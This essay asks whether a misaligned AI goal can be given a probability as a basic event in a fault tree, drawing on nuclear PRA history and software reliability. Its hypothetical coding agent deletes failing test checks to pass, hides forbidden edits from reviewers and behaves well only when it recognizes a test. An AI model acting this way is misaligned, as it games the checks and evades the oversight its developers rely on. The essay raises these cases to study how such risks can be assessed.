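# Can a misaligned goal be a basic event with a probability in a fault tree?

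## Fault trees, basic events and two kinds of probability

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely and how severe accidents are. The analyst lists the paths that could lead to an accident and gives each a probability. Nuclear engineers first applied the method at full scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and other industries have since adopted it. One of its main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that breaks one unwanted outcome into combinations of smaller events. The analyst assigns probabilities to the events at the bottom and uses them to compute the probability of the outcome at the top.

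Since 2016 researchers have also drawn fault trees for accidents with advanced AI, some of which include unsafe goals. The underlying worry is that an AI system may have a misaligned goal, an aim or disposition that leads it to act against what its developers intend. Researchers dispute whether such a goal can be a basic event at the bottom of a fault tree, with its own probability. Engineers can count how often pumps fail, but nobody has a comparable count for misaligned goals, so a probability assigned to one is only a measure of how strongly the analyst believes that the system has it. Defenders of PRA accept such probabilities for any uncertain state, including design flaws. Critics object that misalignment is not a discrete event, that it changes the behavior of safeguards (the measures meant to stop a hazard from becoming harm), and that nobody knows the structure of the tree.

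### A valve and two pumps

Most later accounts of fault tree analysis go back to the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published as NUREG-0492. The handbook grew out of a training course for the Commission's staff and contractors. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) described it as the leading technical source on the subject.

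One of its examples is a water supply. Two pumps side by side and a single valve stand between a water source and a reactor. The unwanted outcome, which engineers call the top event, is that no water reaches the reactor. If the analyst ignores the pipes, this happens when the valve fails closed or when both pumps fail to run. With illustrative probabilities, the tree looks like this:

```
No flow of water to the reactor
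└─ OR
   ├─ Valve fails closed          0.001
   └─ Both pumps fail to run
      └─ AND
         ├─ Pump 1 fails to run   0.01
         └─ Pump 2 fails to run   0.01
```

The words OR and AND mark gates. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Vesely and colleagues add that the inputs to an OR gate are more specific versions of the event above it. For example, "valve closed through human error" is one way for the valve to be closed. The inputs to an AND gate, by contrast, are different in kind from the event above, and together they cause it.

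A minimal cut set is a smallest set of bottom events that together bring about the top event. The water supply has two of them: the valve alone, and the two pumps together. In larger trees the same event often turns up in several places, and the analyst needs algebra to find the cut sets. Write A and B for the pump failures, C for the valve failure, a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND. The Handbook has a more tangled tree whose top event is

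T = (A + B + C) · (C + A·B).

Multiplying out and removing repeated events within terms, as well as repeated terms, gives A·C + A·B + B·C + C + A·B·C. The term A·C adds nothing, because C has occurred whenever A·C occurs. The same is true of B·C and A·B·C. This leaves T = C + A·B, the same expression as for the water supply, so two trees that look quite different can have the same cut sets. Doing this by hand soon becomes impractical. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events that had more than 64 million cut sets.

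If the pumps fail independently, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities to give 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The OR gate then adds the valve's 0.001, for a total of 0.0011. An exact calculation would also subtract the probability that both cut sets occur at once, which here is one in ten million. Leaving it out is called the "rare event approximation", and it slightly overstates the probability of failure. Fault tree analysts accept this because they mostly care about orders of magnitude.

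The assumption that the pumps fail independently matters far more. Two events are independent when the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Without independence the rule for an AND gate is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and the last factor can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose that both pumps draw on the same power supply, so that a failure of pump 1 is often a sign that pump 2 has failed too. Each pump still fails once in a hundred demands, and the valve remains independent of both:

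| Chance that pump 2 fails, given that pump 1 has failed | Both pumps fail | No flow to the reactor | Share due to the pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 50% |
| 1 (always fail together) | 0.01 | 0.011 | 91% |

The total rises tenfold, which changes the advice to the engineer. The valve is the weak point in the top row, but in the bottom row a better valve would hardly help, and the money should go into separate power supplies. Vesely and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a tree in which every cut set has two or more members can give a result far below the true figure. They would then use the result to compare designs, not as an absolute probability.

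Dependence also arises when the first failure changes the system. If a standby unit takes over after pump 1 fails, "pump 2 fails" now describes a failure in a different system from the one the analyst started with. The Handbook handles this by renaming the input "B given the occurrence of A" and, where the causes differ, drawing a separate branch beneath it.

### What can stand at the bottom

A fault tree has to stop at some level of detail. Vesely and colleagues recommend that an analyst who wants a probability stop at component failures for which data are obtainable. The events at the bottom of the tree, which they call primary events and this report calls leaves, come in several kinds.

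A basic event, drawn as a circle, is an initiating fault that needs no further development. *Fault Tree Symbols* (2004), from a US Department of Energy handbook, gives component failures and human errors as the typical cases. An undeveloped event, drawn as a diamond, is a fault that the analyst does not trace further because it matters too little or information is missing. The two work the same way in the algebra. Vesely and colleagues put both kinds of event in the same equations when they work through a tree for the rupture of a pressure tank.

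A conditioning event is a restriction on a gate, drawn as an ellipse beside it. For example, cold weather blocks a fuel line only if the temperature falls below the freezing point of gasoline, so that condition goes in the ellipse.

The house event is named after its symbol. In the 1981 Handbook, it marks something that normally happens and is not a fault, such as a change of operating phase. DOE also uses it for conditions that the analyst assumes as a boundary of the study. In fault tree software, it works as a switch. According to PTC's help page *House Event*, the user turns the event on to set its probability to 1, or off to set it to 0. Analysts use this to include or exclude whole branches of a tree.

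A misaligned goal could in principle take any of these shapes. As a basic event or an undeveloped event it needs a number, though the diamond used for an undeveloped event indicates that it has unexplored causes. As a house event it needs no credence, because the analyst supposes that the system is misaligned, switches the event on and asks how well the safeguards would hold. This gives the chance of harm if the system is misaligned, but not how likely misalignment is.

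### A valve that sticks and a design that may be flawed

A valve that sticks once in a thousand demands has a failure probability of 0.001. This is an aleatory probability, the chance of an outcome in a process that the analyst treats as random. Over a hundred thousand demands, the valve should stick about a hundred times. Vesely and colleagues first define probability in this way, as the share of trials in which an outcome occurs when the number of trials grows without limit.

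Suppose a controller in a sealed case either has a design flaw that makes it fail on every demand or has no flaw. An engineer who cannot open the case, but knows something about the controller's designers, puts the chance of a flaw at 0.001. This is an epistemic probability, or credence, which measures how strongly someone believes a proposition given what they know.

The engineer's figure of 0.001 is not a probability under the frequency definition. Vesely and colleagues note that tossing a coin with two tails is not a random experiment, because tails comes up every time. The controller's long-run failure frequency is likewise either 1 or 0. The 0.001 describes the engineer's state of information, so a colleague who has seen the drawings may reasonably assign a different probability to the same controller.

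The valve and the controller look identical in a fault tree for a single demand. Over a thousand demands, the expected number of failures is also one for each. But the chance that the valve sticks at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, while the chance that the controller ever fails is still 0.1%. Adding a second valve that sticks independently reduces the chance that both stick on the same demand to one in a million, but a second controller built to the same design adds no protection against the flaw, so the chance that both fail stays at one in a thousand.

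The valve and the controller also differ in how much we can learn from a test. One successful demand is almost no evidence about the valve's reliability, but it rules out the flaw in the controller. This is partly due to the choice of example, because a flaw that acts only under rare conditions can go undetected through any number of tests under ordinary ones.

Most real components involve both kinds of uncertainty. A valve may stick at random, and the engineer may not know whether it does so once in a thousand demands or once in a hundred. In the Handbook's Bayesian method for such cases, the analyst assigns a probability distribution to the possible failure rates from prior knowledge and revises it as failures accumulate. Vesely and colleagues count it as an advantage that the estimate can use engineering experience as well as statistics, but they caution that the starting distribution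 has to represent what the analyst really knows. So credences were part of fault tree practice by 1981. In that method, though, the credence is about the rate of a random process and will be corrected by data from running the valve, while the credence for the sealed controller is about the basic event itself.

The Handbook allows a fixed failure probability for a new component because of manufacturing defects, a case closer to that of the controller. Any given unit either has the defect or doesn't, but defects vary from unit to unit, so an inspector can estimate the probability by counting the defective units in a batch. This doesn't work for a design flaw, which is in every unit of the batch or in none.

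Advanced AI systems are mostly on the controller's side of this divide. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) judge the uncertainty about them to be largely epistemic. They point out that the historical record is thin, that outside researchers lack access to the systems, and above all that developers use an optimisation procedure to fit billions of internal values to data, so nobody designs the parts individually.

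### How a misaligned goal differs from a broken part

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to write software. The developers want correct programs, and in training they reward the agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. Training might produce an agent disposed to write correct code, or one disposed to get the tests to pass. On most tasks nobody could tell the two apart, since correct code passes the tests. But when the agent with the unwanted disposition gets a task it cannot solve, it opens the test file and deletes the check that its code was failing.

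The agent read the files correctly, found a workable plan and carried it out, so nothing broke. Reliability engineers do have a category for problems in which nothing breaks. Vesely and colleagues call it a command fault, meaning that a component operates properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Their example is a drawbridge that suddenly lifts a few feet because the attendant gave an untimely command. The bridge worked properly, and the analyst can trace the bad command to the attendant and put the leaf there.

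That search soon becomes difficult for the software agent, because the bad command comes from inside the same trained network that does the useful work. An analyst could try to trace the misaligned goal back to the reward that counted passed tests and to whatever in training turned that reward into a disposition. The goal would then be an intermediate event with leaves of its own. But Touzet and colleagues observe that developers lack a complete blueprint of such a system's internal logic. This is a reason to stop at the goal and call it a leaf, though a critic could also see it as a reason to doubt that choice.

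A failed pump also does less than it should, whereas an agent with a misaligned goal puts working abilities to the wrong use. Such an agent may be more dangerous the more capable it is, and it may look for a way around a safeguard. The phrase "aim or disposition" in the definition covers both a system that plans towards an end of its own and one that has picked up a bad habit, and the parties to the dispute do not all mean the same thing by a misaligned goal.

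A misaligned goal is not a more specific version of "harm occurs", so by the Handbook's rule it cannot be a direct input to an OR gate below that event. An AND gate must combine it with the failure of some safeguard. Suppose the analyst's credence in the misaligned goal is 0.1, and a human reviewer misses one forbidden edit in a hundred. The reviewer's figure is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard does not work on an occasion when it is needed. If the reviewer's errors are random and the goal does not affect their rate, the AND gate gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

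This is the same number as the valve's, but it can't be used in the same way. Suppose that a misaligned agent would attempt a forbidden edit on each of a thousand occasions. An analyst who treats 0.001 as a rate, as for the valve, will report a 63% chance of at least one success. The correct figure is 0.1 × (1 − 0.99^1000), or about 10%, because an edit almost certainly succeeds at some point if the agent has the goal and never does if it lacks it. With several copies of the agent, the same mistake can understate the risk. If two copies share the same training and therefore the same goal, the chance that both are misaligned is 0.1, and an analyst who multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 understates it tenfold. Both errors come from treating a credence as a failure rate, and neither rules out using a credence as a leaf.

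### What a leaf has to satisfy

A leaf must meet three conditions to have either kind of probability. Critics deny that a misaligned goal meets any of them.

A basic event must either occur or not occur, because the algebra of fault trees has no intermediate states. Vesely and colleagues ask the analyst to write down exactly what each fault is and when it occurs. They concede that partial failures are awkward even for hardware, since a valve can open to any degree. Analysts usually set a threshold, or list "closes less than halfway" as a separate outcome. Critics say that misalignment has no natural threshold. An agent might tamper with tests in one kind of task and never in another, or do it only under pressure. An analyst can still impose a threshold, but the probability will then depend on where it is set.

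Its probability also has to combine with the others. Independence is sufficient for this but not necessary, because an AND gate also works with dependent events if the analyst knows the conditional probabilities. For the software agent, the analyst needs the chance that the reviewer misses an edit *given* that the agent wants it to go through. A reviewer who misses one careless edit in a hundred might miss half of those that an agent has taken care to disguise. The result would then be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, fifty times the earlier figure, with the credence in misalignment unchanged. Critics hold that the goal alters the safeguards in this way, so failure rates measured on well-behaved systems do not apply to misaligned ones. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

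Finally, the analyst has to know where in the tree the event belongs. Vesely and colleagues write that a fault tree can succeed only if the analyst has a "clear and complete understanding of the system". The tree contains only the faults that the analyst thought credible, and a path that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, as if its probability were zero. Not knowing which events belong in a model, or how they combine, is structural uncertainty, and critics say that with misaligned AI it is far greater than the uncertainty about any single number. In the water supply example, if the reactor in fact needs both pumps, the AND gate should have been an OR gate, and the probability of the top event is about 0.021 instead of 0.0011. The probabilities of the three leaves stay the same, and more data on the valve or the pumps would not correct the error.

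## The case for a probability on any uncertain state, 1975 to 1994

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. They wanted to know how likely a core melt was, but no commercial reactor had suffered one. An official study in 1957 had estimated the harm a large reactor accident could do, but it gave no probabilities because nobody then thought it possible to estimate them. The engineer Norman Rasmussen directed the first full attempt, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he believed he could estimate the overall risk by adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. Hanauer, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, was persuaded but still wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

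Rasmussen's team broke the reactor down into subsystems and looked for failure data on each. They borrowed data from other industries when nuclear data were scarce and relied on engineers' judgment when there were no data, so some of the probabilities in their PRA were credences.

### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

The study provoked so much criticism that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the fault tree method sound and recommended wider use. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The team had claimed to be right within a factor of five, which the reviewers thought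 was too small. Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

Lewis and colleagues call subjective probabilities "necessary and appropriate", since Rasmussen's team could have drawn no quantitative conclusions without them. Their example of a good subjective probability is the final odds at a horse race, which are only the opinions of handicappers and the public but match the results remarkably well over many races. They add that engineers had supplied judgments about individual steps, often of a kind they knew from experience, and that nobody on the team had guessed the probability of a core melt directly. The reviewers saw a danger of really major errors only where there was no experience at all, as with the failure of a nuclear pressure vessel, and they asked for extra caution there.

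They also accepted that an analyst can be unsure which model of a system is right. If P(M) is the probability of failure according to model M, and Q(M) is the analyst's credence that M is the right model, the overall probability is

P = sum over all models of P(M) × Q(M),

provided that the models cover every possibility and do not overlap. A misaligned goal fits this formula. The two "models" are then that the AI system has the goal and that it does not, and Q is the credence that would go on the leaf.

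The problem was how the team chose its models and credences. One calculation estimated the probability that three adjacent control rods would all fail to enter the core, which they must do to stop the chain reaction. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred also disables the other two rods, the probability is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of the two, 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues write that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered 10⁻¹² absurd, and pointed out that the arithmetic mean is roughly 10⁻⁶, hundreds of times the team's answer.

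The reviewers preferred a later analysis by the Commission's staff, which started from a real failure. At a German reactor, all the new relays in the shutdown circuit were defective because their protective coating had not cured. This was one failure in 659 reactor-years. If such a defect goes unnoticed for an average of two weeks before a monthly test reveals it, the shutdown system fails in about 6 of every 100,000 demands, four or five times the estimate in WASH-1400. Where there was too little data even for this kind of estimate, the reviewers wanted upper and lower bounds instead of a single number.

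WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the Commission as responding that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. The industry disagreed about the estimate but much less about the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had most likely overstated the mean risk by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

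Lewis and the other reviewers did think Rasmussen's team was right to leave out sabotage, because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. An AI system with certain misaligned goals might also plan to cause damage, as a saboteur does. Defenders of PRA can therefore cite the review to support using subjective probabilities, but not to support assigning one to everything.

### Kaplan and Garrick's two levels

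Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave the defenders a vocabulary in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They hold that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. They define risk as the set of all triplets (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p is its likelihood and x is the damage it would cause. They reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance.

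They use p to mean a credence, and reserve "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined. They use a lottery to give credences a scale. A basket holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, thoroughly mixed, and you draw one blindfolded. They define "probability 0.632" as your confidence that its number will be 632 or less. If you then say that your horse will win tomorrow with probability 0.632, we know exactly how confident you are, even though the race will happen only once.

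Kaplan and Garrick argue that when there is too little data, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability", because probability is for handling a lack of data, while statistics is for handling the data one has. They are replying to people who often say that they cannot use probability because they have too little data.

Kaplan and Garrick then combine the two in what they call "probability of frequency". An analyst who does not know the frequency of a scenario uses a probability curve over the possible values, much as the *Fault Tree Handbook*'s Bayesian method does for failure rates. The average of the curve is the probability for a single trial, but the full curve contains more information.

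Suppose a developer trains many AI agents by the same procedure. One analyst is sure that 20% of them are misaligned. Another thinks that either all of them are misaligned or none are, and gives "all" a probability of 0.2. Both analysts therefore assign 0.2 to the basic event that a particular agent is misaligned. But the first gives a probability of 0.04 that two agents are both misaligned, while the second gives 0.2. If they learn that one agent is misaligned, the first still gives 0.2 for the next agent, and the second now gives 1. A fault tree that lists only 0.2 doesn't show this disagreement, but a probability-of-frequency curve would.

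In *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties*, Kaplan (1993) later applied the same distinctions to uncertainty about what happens inside a reactor after its core has melted. Some of that uncertainty is about what will physically happen under given conditions, so it is more like the sealed controller than the sticking valve.

Kaplan and Garrick also answered critics who worried about scenarios nobody had thought of. They added a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and gave it a probability. Their evidence for that probability was that no such scenario had occurred yet, since any that had would be on the list. They also pointed out that the list is incomplete for every alternative to nuclear power too, so incompleteness alone is no reason to prefer one option to another.

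The strength of the evidence depends on the rates being compared. The Lewis review counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. Suppose an analyst gives equal credence to two rates for unlisted accidents, one per 100 reactor-years and one per 10,000. After 300 reactor-years without such an accident, the credence in the higher rate falls from 50% to about 5%. If the rates are instead one per 10,000 and one per 100,000, that credence falls only to 49%. Parry (1981) made a similar point against an industry analysis that defended WASH-1400. He wrote that the absence of core melts was consistent with the study's estimate but did not show whether the estimate was valid.

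### Why credences should obey the rules of probability

The nuclear engineer George Apostolakis gave the most general statement of the defenders' position in *Science* in 1990. He held that subjective Bayesian probability is the right framework for rare events in technological systems, because analysts have to combine expert opinion with whatever observations they have. On this view, a software design fault can have a probability just as a pump failure can. Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites him for the point in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. She argues that Bayesian probabilities cover both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and that an analysis in words alone makes risks hard to compare and tends to miss the dependencies between events.

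In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out the classic argument, based on bets, that a degree of belief should follow the same rules as the frequency of heads in coin tosses.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an AI agent is misaligned and nothing otherwise. An analyst's credence that the agent is misaligned is defined here as the price, in dollars, at which the analyst would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. A credence of 0.2 means a price of 20 cents. The stakes are small, so attitudes to large losses don't affect the price.

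Suppose the analyst prices the ticket for "misaligned" at 20 cents and the ticket for "not misaligned" at 70 cents. An opponent buys both for 90 cents. Exactly one will pay out, so the opponent collects $1 and the analyst loses 10 cents whether or not the agent is misaligned. If the prices add up to more than $1, the opponent sells both tickets to the analyst. The analyst can avoid a certain loss only if the two credences add up to 1. The same reasoning gives the addition rule for any set of mutually exclusive events.

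The rule behind the AND gate takes one more kind of bet, which the parties call off, with a refund, if a condition fails. Suppose the analyst's credence that the agent is misaligned is 0.2, and that the analyst would pay 90 cents for a $1 bet that the agent passes a safety test, called off if the agent is not misaligned. The price of a ticket for "misaligned and passes" should then be 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 cents. If the analyst prices it at 10 cents, the opponent can make three trades with the analyst:

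| Opponent's trade | Misaligned, passes | Misaligned, fails | Not misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "misaligned and passes" for $0.10 | +0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sells the called-off bet on "passes" for $0.90 | −0.10 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Sells nine-tenths of a ticket on "misaligned" for $0.18 | −0.72 | −0.72 | +0.18 |
| Opponent's total gain | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

The opponent gains 8 cents in every case, the difference between 18 and 10. If the price is above 18 cents, the opponent reverses the trades. Conversely, an analyst whose credences obey the rules of probability never faces a set of bets that is certain to lose. De Finetti called such credences coherent.

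Bayes' rule follows because the chance that the agent is misaligned and passes also equals the chance that it passes times the chance that it is misaligned given a pass. To use the rule for learning, the analyst must also commit to adopting the chance of misalignment given a pass as the new chance of misalignment once the agent has passed. If the analyst plans to do anything else, an opponent who knows the plan can again arrange a guaranteed profit.

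Most defenders use the bets only to expose inconsistency in a risk analyst's credences, which leads to bad decisions even when nobody is betting. Paté-Cornell reaches a similar conclusion from axioms about rational preferences, one of which forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Updating on a passed test

The argument applies to an AI system once the proposition is definite enough to bet on. As *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out, a probability always refers to a specified event or type of event. For the software agent that tampers with its tests, the proposition M might be that the agent alters the tests at least one time in ten when it cannot solve a coding task and nobody seems to be watching. The cutoff is arbitrary, and M leaves out every other way the agent could be misaligned.

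Say that the analyst's prior credence in M is 0.2. The developers give the agent a set of impossible tasks and check whether it touches the test files. The test has two error rates. An agent for which M is false (call it aligned, for short) fails 5% of the time, perhaps because it corrects a typing error in a test file, so it passes with probability 0.95. A misaligned agent passes with probability m. By Bayes' rule, the credence in M after a pass is

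P(M given pass) = (0.2 × m) / (0.2 × m + 0.8 × 0.95).

| Chance that a misaligned agent passes (m) | Credence in M after a pass | Credence in M after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.6% | 82% |
| 0.50 | 11.6% | 71% |
| 0.90 | 19.1% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 0% |

With m at 0.10, a pass reduces the credence that the agent is misaligned almost eightfold. With m at 0.90, a pass hardly changes it. At 0.95 the two kinds of agent are equally likely to pass, so the result is no evidence either way. In the bottom row, a pass slightly raises the credence, and a fail reduces it to zero, because only aligned agents ever fail.

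A high m is plausible if a misaligned agent can tell a test from real work and behaves well during tests. Repeating the test may not help either. In the row where m is 0.50, if a misaligned agent has an independent 50% chance of passing each test, the credence in M falls to about 0.04% after ten passes. But if half of all misaligned agents recognize every test and pass all ten, while the other half fail every one, the credence after ten passes is about 17%. This is higher than the 11.6% after a single pass, because an aligned agent has about a 40% chance of at least one innocent slip in ten tests, while a misaligned agent that recognizes every test never slips.

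So the answer depends heavily on m, and m is itself a credence unless somebody has measured it. To measure it, developers would need agents that they already know are misaligned and that resemble the agent in question. A reactor engineer can look at similar turbines in similar plants, as Kaplan and Garrick recommend for a turbine at a particular site, but it is much less clear what would count as a similar agent.

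### Coherence and good judgment

The betting argument shows that an analyst may have a credence in M, even though M is a fixed fact about one system, with no frequency to observe. It also shows that such credences must obey the rules of probability. This is enough to defeat the objection that a subjective number has no place in a fault tree at all.

An analyst with a prior of 0.02 and another with a prior of 0.5 can both be coherent, so coherence alone does not make a probability a good one. If m is 0.90, a passed test takes the first to 1.9% and the second to 48.6%, which leaves them about as far apart as before. Kaplan and Garrick, however, claim that two rational people with the same information must assign the same probabilities, and in that sense they call their measure of risk objective. Their claim needs a rule for turning shared information into a prior, which the betting argument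 does not supply. The racetrack handicappers deserve trust because their odds have been tested in thousands of races, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting misaligned goals. Paté-Cornell accepts a version of this limit when she writes that experts are best used only on the parts of an analysis where they have real experience, and that some may not know what they don't know.

The argument also doesn't show that an analyst must have a single probability, because it assumes that the analyst will buy and sell at the same price. Someone who would pay at most 5 cents for the ticket on M, and sell it for at least 40, refuses many bets but is not exposed to a sure loss. Aven and Zio (2011) discuss ways to represent this kind of uncertainty, including imprecise probabilities, which use a range. Such a range is close to the bounds that the Lewis reviewers asked for.

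It also has to be possible to settle the bets. If nobody could ever find out whether the agent has a misaligned goal, nobody would know which ticket had won. A defender can reply that the bets are imaginary and an imaginary judge could settle them, but even that judge would need to know what counts as a misaligned goal.

The table of trades justifies multiplying the credence in M by the probability of a further event *given M*, but not by the event's overall rate. If a safeguard fails once in a hundred uses on ordinary systems, multiplying a credence of 0.2 in M by 0.01 is right only if a misaligned goal leaves that failure rate unchanged. That depends on the safeguard and the system, and an analyst whose probabilities are coherent can still be badly wrong about it.

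### Watson's alternative

Coherent analysts can disagree this much, which raises the question of what the figure at the top of a fault tree represents. Watson (1994) addresses this question for nuclear and chemical plants in *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis*. (Probabilistic safety analysis, or PSA, is another name for PRA.) He concluded that the probabilities in a PSA are products of the calculation the analyst has chosen, although people often read them as measures of a physical property of the plant. He saw a PSA as an argument about safety or a framework for debating it, rather than a representation of objective truth. He suggested that rival parties could each prepare a PSA to argue their own side.

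This fits the case of the software agent quite well. A developer could publish an analysis with a prior of 0.02, and a critic could publish one with a prior of 0.5. Readers would see how much of the disagreement comes from the prior and how much from the assumed pass rate, and could ask each side for its reasons. But a regulator could no longer treat "below one in a million" as a fact about the system, since another analyst might get a different figure without making a mistake.

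Yellman and Murray (1995) argued in *Comment on 'The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis'* that Watson had overreacted to the subjectivity in any complex PSA. They warned that his view could easily lead people to think such analyses meaningless. They proposed interpreting every probability as a relative frequency, defined broadly enough to include anyone's proper numerical statement of how likely an event is. They accepted that some analyses would be better than others, but insisted that each should be "a search for truth" rather than adversarial pleading.

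Watson (1995), in *Response to Yellman & Murray's comment on 'The meaning of probability'*, denied that his argument had this consequence and disputed their claim that relative frequency is the only satisfactory theory of probability. Relative frequency is hard to apply to a single trained agent because it depends on which other agents the analyst puts in the same class. The share that tampers with tests might be small among all coding agents but large among agents trained with the same reward.

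Yellman and Murray's concern about advocacy is harder to dismiss. Someone who treats a PSA purely as an argument has little reason to look for evidence against its conclusion, or to build the harder test that would help show whether M is true. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) later took a more modest position than either side. He argued that quantitative assessment complements traditional safety methods and that peer review is an essential part of it. Reviewers of a 0.2 credence in a misaligned goal would have to ask what evidence led the analyst to that number, and how well the estimate of m would hold up if the agent could recognize the test.

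## Software design faults as an earlier test of the question, 1990 to 2014

When nuclear plants began to replace hard-wired protection circuits with software, risk analysts encountered a real case of the sealed controller. Software doesn't wear out, so any fault in a program has been there since somebody wrote the code, and every copy has it. About twenty years before anyone drew a fault tree for advanced AI, analysts had to decide whether such a fault could have a probability.

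Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, went through licensing in the early 1990s. Its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, ran on about 100,000 lines of code. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, recall that nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was entirely correct. The system was originally required to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. But experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, according to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Reviewers of the safety case for the whole plant then concluded that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted this figure, and later tests of the software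 supported it.

### Fixed faults and random inputs

Some software experts rejected such figures altogether. Bishop and colleagues remember discussions from around 1980 in which opponents insisted that software fails "systematically", so its reliability could not be a matter of probability. A program given the same input in the same internal state always does the same thing. The chance that it fails is therefore either 0 or 1, and an engineer learns nothing by running it again.

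Defenders accept this description of the program but say the randomness comes from its surroundings. A faulty program fails only in certain circumstances, and Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, argues that those circumstances arise at random. Suppose a shutdown program fails whenever two sensors cross their limits within the same millisecond, and never otherwise. If this happens in one emergency in a thousand, the program fails on one demand in a thousand, although nothing inside it is random.

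The failure probability therefore depends on both the program and its surroundings. The same program would fail a hundred times as often in a plant where the two sensors cross their limits together in one emergency in ten. Engineers call the frequencies of different inputs the operational profile. A test result applies only to the profile used in the test.

If a program handles 4,602 random demands from the right profile without a failure, Bishop and colleagues calculate that an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. A program that failed at exactly that rate would have only a 1% chance (0.999^4602) of passing the test. The engineer must also be sure of recognizing every failure. Rushby thinks that tests of this kind cannot support claims much stronger than one failure in 1,000, and notes that testing for an aircraft requirement of one failure in a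 billion hours would take 114,000 years.

This answers the objection for the rate at which a faulty program fails, but not for whether the program has a fault at all. No random process decides that afresh on each demand, so its probability must have another basis.

### How the nuclear field settled it

The US National Research Council considered the question for American reactors in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997). Its committee saw three choices. An analyst could estimate a failure probability for the software from the best available data and random tests, assume that the software never fails or always fails (which a fault tree represents with a house event), or give up probabilistic analysis of the plant. The committee thought the last choice impractical.

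Many analysts who were uneasy about software probabilities left the software out of the fault tree. The committee pointed out that this is the same as assuming the software never fails. Suppose a shutdown system fails through hardware once in 100,000 demands, and tests show that its software fails at most once in 1,000. Including the software raises the tree's failure probability from 0.00001 to as much as 0.00101, about a hundred times as high. Assuming the software always fails gives a probability of 1, which at least shows the designer that the plant needs a backup.

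The committee acknowledged that software engineers disagreed about whether anyone could accurately assess a failure probability for software, or whether software fails randomly at all. It still agreed that analysts could use such a probability to judge how much digital failures matter to the whole plant, and that including them in a PRA was "preferable to the alternative of ignoring software failures". This use does not require the probability to be correct, because an analyst can try 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 in turn and learn whether the software matters without knowing which value is closest to the truth. The committee also concluded that assigning a probability to software failure is not substantially different from assigning one to many other rare events.

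Eight years later, Zhu (2005) wrote in *Integrating Software Behavior into Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that PRA practice still "overwhelmingly neglects" software's contribution to risk.

In 2008 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to convene experts on software reliability and probabilistic risk assessment to find a "philosophical basis" for including software failures in risk models. Brookhaven reported on the workshop in 2009, and the NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013) repeats the experts' conclusions. They agreed that software failure is "basically a deterministic process", and that we describe it with probabilities because we don't know all the variables that define it. They also agreed that software fails, that its failure rates and probabilities are meaningful, and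 that models of digital systems can include them.

This goes further than the reply about random inputs. If probability makes up for missing knowledge, as Kaplan and Garrick had argued, an analyst may assign a probability to the presence of a fault in the code as well as to the arrival of the input that triggers it.

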